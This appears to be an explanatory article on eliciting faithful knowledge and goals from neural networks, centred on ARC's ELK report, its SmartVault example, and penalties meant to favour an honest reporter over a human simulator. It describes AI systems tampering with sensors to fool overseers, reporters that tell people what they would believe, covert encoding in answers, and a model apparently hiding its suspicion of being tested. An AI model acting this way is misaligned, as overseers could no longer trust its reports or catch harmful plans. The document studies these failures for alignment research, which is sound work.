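# Eliciting Faithful Knowledge and Goals from Trained Neural Networks

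## What it means to read a network's beliefs and goals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Some networks answer questions in text, while others forecast what a camera will record or steer a robot through a building. To do these tasks well, a network often needs information about the world that it does not have to state in its output. Researchers call this latent knowledge. A network may also contain something that works like a plan or a preference for some outcomes over others. Eliciting this content means finding it inside the network, putting it into terms a person can understand, and checking the result against the network's computation. A report or an extracted representation is faithful if it matches what that computation depends on.

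"Belief" and "goal" are convenient words for this content and imply nothing about consciousness. There is a separate dispute over how much a representation must do to count as a belief.

### How training produces concepts that nobody chose

Engineers choose a network's architecture (its layers of computation and the connections between them), its training data and a training algorithm. The weights usually start out random. The algorithm feeds the network an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes the changes. It repeats this, often many millions of times. No one enters a definition of a door or a lie. Training tends to strengthen the internal quantities that most help to reduce the error, whether they track something familiar, such as doors, or something with no name in any human language.

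In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei credits to his colleague Chris Olah.

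In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point in a virtual house while sensing only their own movement. These agents had a general-purpose memory with no spatial structure, and they were rewarded only for making progress and arriving. They reached the target about 95% of the time in houses they had never entered. The researchers then copied the memory of an agent that had finished its trip into a second agent, which they had trained to start from such memories. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85% on a measure of route efficiency, compared with 63% for the first. Something like a map had formed in the first agent's memory, although its training had not explicitly required one. The team found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera.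 They conjecture that sight made the task easy enough to solve in simpler ways. A modest change in training conditions may therefore affect whether a network forms a map at all.

To read a network's beliefs and goals, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer, so activations are computed afresh for each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record every activation exactly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this advantage with neuroscience, where researchers have to decode brain activity from scans.

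Researchers can have exact access to a network's numbers without understanding what they represent. Barez and colleagues explain that a single unit often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so researchers commonly look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations that rise and fall with some property of the input. Even then, people may not have a word for that property. The set of concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world is called its ontology, and a model's ontology need not match a person's.

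### Why outputs are not enough

Reading a network's beliefs is useful because its outputs can be accurate and still leave out what people need to know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example. A model, the predictor, forecasts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast footage looks best to human judges. Some actions improve the footage by interfering with the camera, so that a vault's camera, for instance, goes on showing a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the interference somewhere in its computation, but the judges see only a diamond. The search can therefore settle on a plan that deceives them, even though nobody designed it to deceive and the forecast is correct.

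We can ask a language model about its beliefs and goals, but its answers may not be true. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that a language model first learns to continue human text, and because people often write false things, the likeliest continuation is not always true. Later training can add other pressures toward false answers. Anthropic has built a tool that turns activations of its Claude models into short English descriptions, and the company reports in *natural language autoencoders* that these descriptions mention a suspicion of being tested more often than Claude's replies do. The descriptions could be wrong, so this is only suggestive evidence that Claude sometimes suspects a test without saying so, which would be a concern for anyone who relies on behavioural tests.

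### World model, planner, utility function

An ideal reading of an agent would divide it into three parts. A world model is an internal representation of the environment's state and of how that state changes. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent's choices tend to bring about. A planner combines the two. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the world model's probability that action a in situation s leads to outcome s′, and U(s′) for the utility of that outcome. In the simplest case the planner picks the action a with the largest expected utility:

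Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′), summed over all outcomes s′.

Suppose the exit has utility 10 and every other outcome has utility 0. If the world model gives the left corridor a 90% chance of leading to the exit and the right corridor a 60% chance, their expected utilities are 9 and 6, so the agent goes left.

This division is attractive because people could examine each part separately. They could consult the world model about the camera whatever the agent's goals were, and they could inspect the utility function for goals they object to and perhaps replace it. The division would also make failures easier to diagnose. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that conflating them hides whether a failure came from wrong predictions or wrong objectives.

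Training does not guarantee that a network represents its beliefs and goals in separate parts. The training error depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that work differently inside but produce the same outputs get the same score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a single network without separate modules could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, spread through its weights and activations. Other networks may have less to find. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to locate and redirect the goals of a small agent in a toy world. It concluded that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes, which could be partly redirected, but no redirectable long-range reasoning towards a goal.

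A further obstacle is mathematical, because a single number can combine what an agent "understands" about its environment with what it "values". *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has learned the value of each square of a maze for reaching one goal. The value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. If γ = 0.9, two squares that each lie three steps from the goal both have the value 0.9³, about 0.73. Nobody can tell from the value of a move alone which of the two squares the agent has learned to associate with it, so a wrong map of the maze would fit the agent's values as well as the right one.

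Adding goals can distinguish these squares. If a second goal is two steps from one square and five from the other, the values for that goal are 0.81 and 0.59. Letcher and colleagues prove that for agents of this kind, training on a rich enough set of goals determines a single world model, which an outsider who knows the rewards can then compute. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from behaviour, proving that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. These results are grounds for optimism about one of the three parts, but both methods recover the world model by assuming the goals are known. Methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour usually assume the world model is known, and a person facing an unfamiliar network may know neither. Neither theorem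 shows that the world model sits in a separate part of the activations where a person could read it.

### One door and three claims

Suppose a network steers a robot through buildings, and in each building the only way out is a door in either the east or the west wall. A researcher who says that the network "knows where the door is" could mean any of these:

- The position of the door is decodable: a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, can tell east from west.
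- The network uses the information, so that the robot would move differently if the activations carried the other position.
- A report in human language, such as "the door is in the east wall", correctly states what the network represents.

Each needs its own evidence, and the cheapest to test is decodability. The researcher runs the network in many buildings, records its activations, and labels each recording 1 for east or 0 for west. A linear probe then computes

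p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, and w is a list of the same length that the probe learns. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results; b is one more learned number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z = w·h + b to a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of "east". With h = (2, 0.5, −1), w = (1.5, −0.4, 0.2) and b = −1, the total is 1.6 and p is about 0.83. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the network. The researcher then tests the probe on buildings that were not used to fit it.

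Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), though similar classifiers had already appeared in research on language. The probes are deliberately simple because a more elaborate one could compute the door's position from raw sensor data that survives in the activations, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. But a linear probe can miss information that a different method might recover, so its failure does not show that the information is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

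The usual score for a probe used as a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a probe gives three east buildings scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two west buildings scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the east building scores higher in five of the six east-west pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when positive cases are very rare.

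*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares looking inside a model with looking at its output. A prompt instructed Gemma-2-9b to conceal answers that it could otherwise give. One detector used only the model's output probabilities, while another used its activations. As the model gave its false answers with more confidence, the AUROC of the output-based detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of the activation-based detector stayed near 0.95. The result covers one model and one way of inducing concealment, but it is what we would expect if activations contain information that outputs don't reveal.

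Decodability may be enough for an alarm of this sort, but it does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. The robot's activations might carry the door's position because the camera image contains it, while the robot finds its way out by following the left-hand wall. To test whether the robot uses the door's position, the researcher needs a causal intervention, which means changing chosen activations and observing how the network's later behaviour changes. One version, activation patching, copies activations from a run with a west door into a run with an east door. If the robot now heads west, the copied activations influence its route.

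In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. At one stage, the network has 32,768 activations in 128 grids, and 11 of the grids seemed to track the cheese. The team replaced the values in those 11 grids with values from other mazes, then checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place, so the grids mainly, but not only, encode the cheese's position. Raising a single activation often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too. The agent also sometimes ignored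 the cheese and went to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training, so even a complete account of the 11 grids would leave out one of the agent's goals.

A probe can read information from activations that don't affect a network's answer, and it can do poorly on activations that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in an image and keeps separate activations for each region of the image. In its last layers, probes on the regions containing objects read the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same regions, but patching there could change the answer from one object to two. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in language models.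 They broke a model's activations into simpler components and found that only about 12% of the components with the most weight in a probe for truth were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

Suppose a probe reads the position of the door, and patching redirects the robot. The sentence "the network represents the door as being in the east wall" could still be false, because the word "door" came from the researcher's labels and the network may track any gap wide enough to drive through. Every such gap in the training buildings was a door, so the probe and the intervention would give the same results either way until the robot enters a building with a low open window.

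A faithful report can also be false about the building. If a mirror has misled the network into placing the door on the wrong side, a faithful report gives the wrong side, because it describes what the network believes. A report can be correct without being faithful, which is harder to catch. An added component meant to read the activations might instead look at the camera image and answer as a person would. Its answers are correct wherever people can see the door, so checking them against the visible door will not reveal that they aren't based on what the network inferred.

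## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report by Christiano and colleagues whose title named the problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim is a training method that gets a model to answer plain questions about the world honestly, even when nobody can check the answers. The central difficulty is that an added component may answer only as a person would.

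### The vault and its reporter

The running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera. The building also has many devices for detecting and stopping thieves, but the owner can't work out how to combine them against a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI searches over sequences of actions. For each one, a predictor forecasts the camera footage, and a model trained on human judgments scores how good that footage looks. The AI then carries out the sequence with the highest score.

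People can judge the footage even when they can't follow the actions, which makes the system useful. But the chosen actions may tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour installing them but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might defeat every sensor, and the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

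They would rather ask the predictor. It first infers what is happening and then generates footage from that. They therefore add a second output, the reporter, which shares the inference stage and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the judges can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

People can supply correct answers for training the reporter only for scenes they understand. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for everyone to notice, and to train the reporter to match what people say happened. It is reasonable to hope that the reporter will then also answer truthfully about scenes people can't follow, because the predictor already represents what is happening in them, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

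### Two reporters with the same training loss

Christiano and colleagues test such hopes theoretically, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes one way the predictor and the human might reason, and then a bad reporter that the strategy could produce in that case. The builder may reply that the case is contradictory, or that training would produce a good reporter after all. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new strategy.

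The breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because a method that depends on models being unable to outsmart people could stop working with little warning as models improve. Testing strategies on paper is also quick. But the game may eliminate strategies that would work on every network anyone builds. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some strategy works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

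In the breaker's opening case, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has a probability for every value it could take, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In a small net for the vault, arrows might run from "tampering" to "diamond in the vault" and from both of these to "footage". Once the values of some nodes are known, the rules of probability give the chances for the rest.

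The predictor uses a very large Bayes net. It conditions on the earlier footage and the planned actions, infers the other nodes, and reads off the later footage. Any tampering that affects the forecast must therefore be represented in the inferred nodes. The human uses a smaller net and fills it in after seeing all the footage and the list of actions. Real networks are messier, but nothing about a Bayes net prevents honest reporting, so a strategy that fails in this simpler setting is hard to trust elsewhere.

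A direct translator answers from what the predictor has inferred. The predictor might have a node for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers with the value that covers that point.

A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and reports what the human would conclude.

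People understand every scene in the training set, so what they would conclude is also what happened, and the two reporters give identical answers:

| Scene | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a quiet night | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| Training: a thief hangs a photograph over the lens in plain view | gone | gone | gone |
| Later: tampering that nobody can see | none | gone | in the vault |

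Training reduces the loss, which here is the difference between the reporter's answers and the labels. Both reporters have the same loss on the training data, so which one training produces depends on other tendencies of the procedure, such as a bias towards simpler functions.

To see how much the reporters' answers can later differ, suppose the owner thinks there is a 0.1% chance of tampering. Whenever there is tampering, the diamond is stolen but the camera still shows it. Without tampering, the camera shows whatever is there, and the owner expects the diamond to survive 95% of the time. The AI considers a sequence of actions that the owner doesn't understand, but from which the predictor infers that tampering is certain. The predicted footage shows the diamond.

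The direct translator computes a probability of 1 for tampering. Tampering means theft, so it reports a probability of 0 that the diamond is in the vault.

The human simulator starts from the owner's 0.1%, since the owner learns nothing from the actions, and applies Bayes' rule to the footage. The diamond can appear on screen because of tampering, with probability 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, or because it is really there, with probability 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.949. Hence

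P(tampering | diamond on screen) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.949) ≈ 0.001,

and the human simulator gives a 99.9% chance that the diamond is in the vault.

If the AI ranks its plans by these answers, the human simulator leads it to tamper. An honest plan might keep the diamond safe 95% of the time and otherwise end in a theft that the camera records. With the human simulator, this plan scores an average of 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.95, while tampering scores 0.999. With the direct translator, the honest plan scores 0.95 and tampering scores 0.

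### Why labelling mistakes favour the simulator

The two reporters score equally well only if the labels contain no mistakes. The labels record what people believed, so a reporter that copies people matches even the wrong labels. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and overlook a theft in five of them. The human simulator makes the same five mistakes and matches every label. The direct translator correctly reports the five thefts, and training penalises it for each one.

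Christiano and colleagues think researchers can probably deal with wrong labels. They could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, or have a second AI point out how a label might be wrong. They could also look for the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter, and recheck or discard them. Anything else in training that favoured the direct translator might also outweigh a few mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same difficulty earlier, considered bad labels more important and expected them to cause trouble once AI became powerful enough. Even with perfect labels, though, the direct translator would fit the training data no better than a reporter that predicts what a person would answer, which is why the rest of the 2021 report mostly assumes the labels are perfect.

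### What would count as a solution

The problem statement begins with an ordinary model M, which some developer trains to minimise a loss L, such as the error in its forecasts of footage. A solution consists of a modified model M⁺, which can also answer a question Q in natural language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The trained M⁺ must meet three conditions:

- It runs in about the same time as M.
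- When nobody asks it a question, its loss L is about as low as M's.
- When someone asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer A′.

The limits on cost exist because developers would be tempted to leave out the reporter if that gave them a better or cheaper model.

Nobody has a formal definition of "knows", so Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew better. In the vault example, the question is whether the diamond is in the room, which is plainly a fact about the outside world. The rival answers, 0% and 99.9%, are far apart. People roughly understand the fact's effects, since a diamond in the room normally appears on camera. The model can also predict how people would talk about diamonds, including in hypothetical cases, so it has not misunderstood the question.

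The remaining signs concern the model's computation. The diamond's location must matter for good forecasts. Some feature of the computation must reliably track that location, and this tracking must lower the model's loss. On this input, the forecast must also fit the real world, where the diamond is gone, much better than a world where it is still there, and the same feature must account for the difference. A probe that can read the diamond's location would not establish all of this.

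These signs are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and nobody can yet test for all of them in an arbitrary network, so people have to judge each case. Christiano and colleagues accept this for now because the strategies they consider fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew the right answer.

### Why narrow questions might be enough

ELK, as they define it, covers only questions that already make sense to people, in cases where anyone who knew the facts would agree on the answer. They call this narrow elicitation. If a model attributes flu to viruses and the people asking attribute it to miasma, or bad air, the model does not have to teach them about viruses. It also does not have to settle whether an object a machine assembled from atoms is really a strawberry.

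The owner of a powerful AI would want to know whether a plan leads somewhere good in the long run. No narrow question covers that, so narrow questions may seem too little to guide the AI. Christiano and colleagues suggest building up an answer by delegation. The owner can't rank possible states of the world in 2300, but can judge the next 24 hours with narrow questions, such as whether they would have eaten, whether anyone would have hurt them, and whether the person on camera is really them or an actor.

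The owner considers all the future selves that the AI's plans might produce and picks the one whose judgment seems most trustworthy as a delegate, H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick in the same way, which gives H₂, and repeats this for many steps. The last delegate has had time to learn things the owner doesn't know. The AI uses this delegate's ratings as the utility function and takes the action the delegate would rate highest.

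The AI would not have to predict these ratings in detail, because whatever the delegates came to want, it could serve them by keeping people safe, gaining resources and influence on their behalf, and leaving the hard decisions until later. This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI competes for influence, that the decisions can wait, and that people who have time to think will mostly think well. Small errors in choosing each delegate could add up, but Christiano and colleagues point out that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices shape who they become.

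Subtle manipulation is harder to deal with. A brilliant marketer might show the owner a ten-second advertisement that leads the owner, five years later, to devote all their effort to making paperclips. The owner could examine each day of those five years and find nothing wrong. The proposed defence is to consider the many other advertisements the owner would have been equally happy to watch. If almost all the resulting future selves dislike the paperclip plan, the AI should distrust the one who likes it.

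But going with the majority of future selves can also go wrong, because most possible mixtures of air might slowly drive people mad without anyone noticing from day to day, and then most future selves would be mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those in which humans evolved. They present this as a rough sketch, meant to show that narrow answers could be enough, and it does make that plausible. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still finds a local version of the idea the most plausible, but adds that ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

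### Three attempts at better data

Even narrow answers are useful only if they come from a direct translator. An obvious way to get one instead of a human simulator is to train on scenes that would fool an observer but whose true outcome someone knows, since a human simulator would get these wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious ways to obtain such scenes.

One approach is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer happens to think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer.

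The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses human concepts but is more thorough than any observer and checks for all 100 flaws. It is wrong only when the predictor has also failed to detect the trick. The direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so the two again perform equally well. The thorough reporter fails later, when the AI finds an attack that depends on something no human knows. For instance, a harmless-looking pattern of activity might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect that people haven't discovered.

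The builder could therefore try to extend what humans know. AI assistants would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results to the operator, who could then stage and label subtler attacks. Researchers have suggested ways to keep these assistants honest, such as breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work.

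The predictor gained its knowledge through whatever changes to the weights reduced its errors in training. The breaker objects here that explaining that knowledge to people could take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more computation to train. A solution to ELK can't use much more computation than training the predictor alone, so it may reach that limit while the predictor still knows things that people don't. The reporter could then simulate a person with the best understanding achievable within the limit.

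The most speculative option, imitative generalization, skips the explanations. A computer searches through possible changes to people's model of the world for the change that would let them, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then adopt the changed model and use it to label scenes. With the same resources, this might find whatever ordinary training can find.

The breaker answers that the best model might have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to say where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. We could watch ourselves walking around but would still have to work out which parts of the simulation were us. They think people might do this much faster than they could have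 discovered the code, but nobody knows how to recognise the right match between a model's concepts and human ones in general.

Other proposals for better data also fail in the worst case. For example, people could install extra sensors, keep their readings out of the predictor's training, and check them before labelling a scene. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that a human simulator could predict those readings too and report what a person would conclude from all of them.

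People could also run experiments afterward and distrust any situation in which a short series of actions would expose something suspicious. But thorough tampering may take longer to expose. If tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose, a 200-step attack takes 10 steps to expose and a 3,100-step attack takes 300. Tampering from scratch to produce the same suspicious evidence would then take fewer than 300 steps, so the worst tampering could look the safest.

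In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An entry could win by handling the counterexamples known so far, even if it did not solve ELK. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested training a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, each labeled by level of care, and then asking for the judgment of an evaluator better than any in the data. ARC objects that the model might learn how the data was produced, and behave badly when given a level of care that the data could never have contained.

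*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The model learns to respond to oversight of widely varying quality, so that in use it can draw on its latent knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want. Since ARC's objection concerns what could happen, the method might still work well on current models.

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists most of the approaches in the 2021 report as ones that ARC no longer pursues. ARC's researchers already doubted that better data alone could solve ELK while the contest was running. They wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the training loss would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers, for instance by penalising a reporter that is too complex or too slow.

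## Penalties meant to make honest reporting easier to learn

When two reporters give the same answer to every training question, only something other than their answers can separate them. Researchers can add a second quantity to the loss, called a regularizer, that depends on how the reporter arrives at its answers. Training then minimises

loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels, so the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor has inferred, and the human simulator, which answers as a person would, both have an answer loss of zero. The one with the smaller penalty wins, even if λ is small.

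They tried five penalties. Each favours the translator under some conditions, but they could also describe conditions under which training with that penalty still produces a bad reporter.

### Size and speed

A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. This suggests penalising the reporter's complexity, for instance by penalising the sum of its squared weights. Training a separate reporter for each question should help further, because a translator that only reports whether a diamond is in the room needs very few definitions, while a simulator still needs the entire human model.

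But the simulator's size depends only on how people think, while the translator's grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Suppose the predictor tracks physical fields and someone asks how many people are in the room. The translator may have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally people. With enough such layers, it becomes larger than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics has a limited number of layers, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

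They make the point precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In their example, people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people talk about objects that sit still, flicker or drift, and a short list of rules covers how the objects behave. The predictor tracks individual cells, so the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and it grows in proportion to the patterns. The rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

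A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. It is meant to favor the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, over the simulator, which has to work through the human model to answer even one question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator could have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, which is slow even when each node takes little work.

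Penalizing running time is still more promising than penalizing size, because the simulator's running time can grow. The simulator draws the best conclusions it can from the footage, and some conclusions are extremely hard to reach. The translator can reuse hard inference that the predictor has already done. For the penalty to work, though, the training scenes must be hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message on camera would not work, because it could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of scenes would give the translator a large enough advantage.

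### The robber who steals only if nobody will notice

The predictor computes the footage last. A reporter that needs the footage to report where the diamond is looks suspicious, because the predictor must have inferred the theft earlier. The third penalty therefore counts the computation needed to produce the activations the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation weren't counted, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work.

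Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rip, because until then it can't predict what someone who watches the whole video will believe.

However, a penalty that rewards early answers also rewards shortcuts. When each further inference adds to the penalty, a reporter does better by looking for any argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter says "safe" once it has an argument that the diamond will be safe. Another reporter might say "safe" once it has an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe so. In training the human is always right, so both arguments lead to the correct label. If the second argument is sometimes available sooner, training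 will favour the reporter that uses it.

Now a very competent robber enters the vault and first alters the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens, leaving no clue that a person could find. The robber will take the diamond only if the theft is sure to go unnoticed. When the predictor has inferred the tampering but not yet the theft, it is already certain that the human will not notice, but not that the diamond is gone. The reporter with the shortcut stops there and answers "safe". The translator continues until the predictor has inferred the theft, and answers "gone".

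The vault's own AI could also produce such a scene. It searches for plans that the reporter will label safe, and this may be the only kind of tampering that receives that label.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether node 38 and node 187 have the same value. Its answers would be gibberish with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with many more predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose counting the predictors with which a reporter's answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage, and penalising the logarithm of that number.

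These predictors can't be counted one by one, so the algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that also works with the reporter. The penalty rises with how much complexity this saves.

The logarithm measures how much information the reporter gives about its predictor. Suppose a full description of the predictor takes 2,000 bits, and only 16 predictors work with a certain reporter. Given the reporter, identifying the right predictor takes just 4 more bits, because 2⁴ = 16. A large translator might therefore save at least as many bits in describing the predictor as its own description takes.

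A bad reporter can get the best possible score here by storing a copy of one particular predictor. Before each answer, it compares a few details of the actual predictor with the copy. If they match, it simulates a human, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor and needs little extra computation. The copy makes the reporter larger, but not by much if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe, since any number of atoms obey the same few laws. So a predictor based on low-level physics, which makes translation complex and slow, could defeat this penalty too.

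This argument is incomplete because a good predictor must also know how the world is likely to be arranged at the start, including what the people in it are like, and describing that takes a lot of information. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

### Answers that don't fit together

A reporter's answers may each look reasonable but form a strange pattern across many scenes. In the simplest case, a person compares two scenes with nearly identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, it is probably simulating a human.

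Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera to make it seem that nothing happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some plans have a feature X that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor represents this effect and assigns a 49% chance to tampering when X is present. People can see X but don't understand what it does, so they still think the chance is 1%.

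When X is present, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. For each of these, the human simulator gives a 50% chance that the vault stopped the robber and a 50% chance that there was tampering instead. Averaged over all scenes with X, it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but well under 1% for both together. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond and about 0.5% for both, as expected for unrelated events (0.49 × 0.01). People could penalise the simulator's odd correlation without knowing how X works.

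To pass this test, a bad reporter could begin with the human simulator's answers, search for features that would produce a suspicious correlation, and adjust the answers to cancel it. Most of this work depends only on the human model, so it takes little computation compared with reading a huge predictor. The reporter must also determine in which direction people are wrong about X, which might require running the predictor many times, though a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could reveal some of the human errors with negligible extra computation.

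This seems the weakest of the five counterexamples, since a model only twice the size of the human one might miss most of the errors that matter. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, whereas people normally also need a preference for simple explanations. But they accept that some consistency check might give honest reporting a large speed advantage.

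### What broke the prize entries

In the 2022 contest, 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The Alignment Research Center described a further counterexample for each family of winning ideas, though some of the counterexamples needed more pessimistic assumptions than before.

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter during training when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. Two scenes can have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. Only the direct translator's answers distinguish these scenes, so its answers should give the second AI more information about the activations.

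A reporter can also pass on information in code, by varying its wording or by choosing its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. But the reporter could still use its answers about facts with little connection to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. People could avoid asking irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant facts open too. The reporter could even use its answer to "was there tampering?" as part of the code.

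**Continuity.** Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might take 1 second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's descriptions of the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same. The human simulator's answer is "the diamond is gone" for the first nine attempts, then switches to "the diamond is there" on the tenth.

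Applying the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's activations. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would change the activations only slightly while describing a very different world. An honest translation would then change more abruptly than a simulated human's answers.

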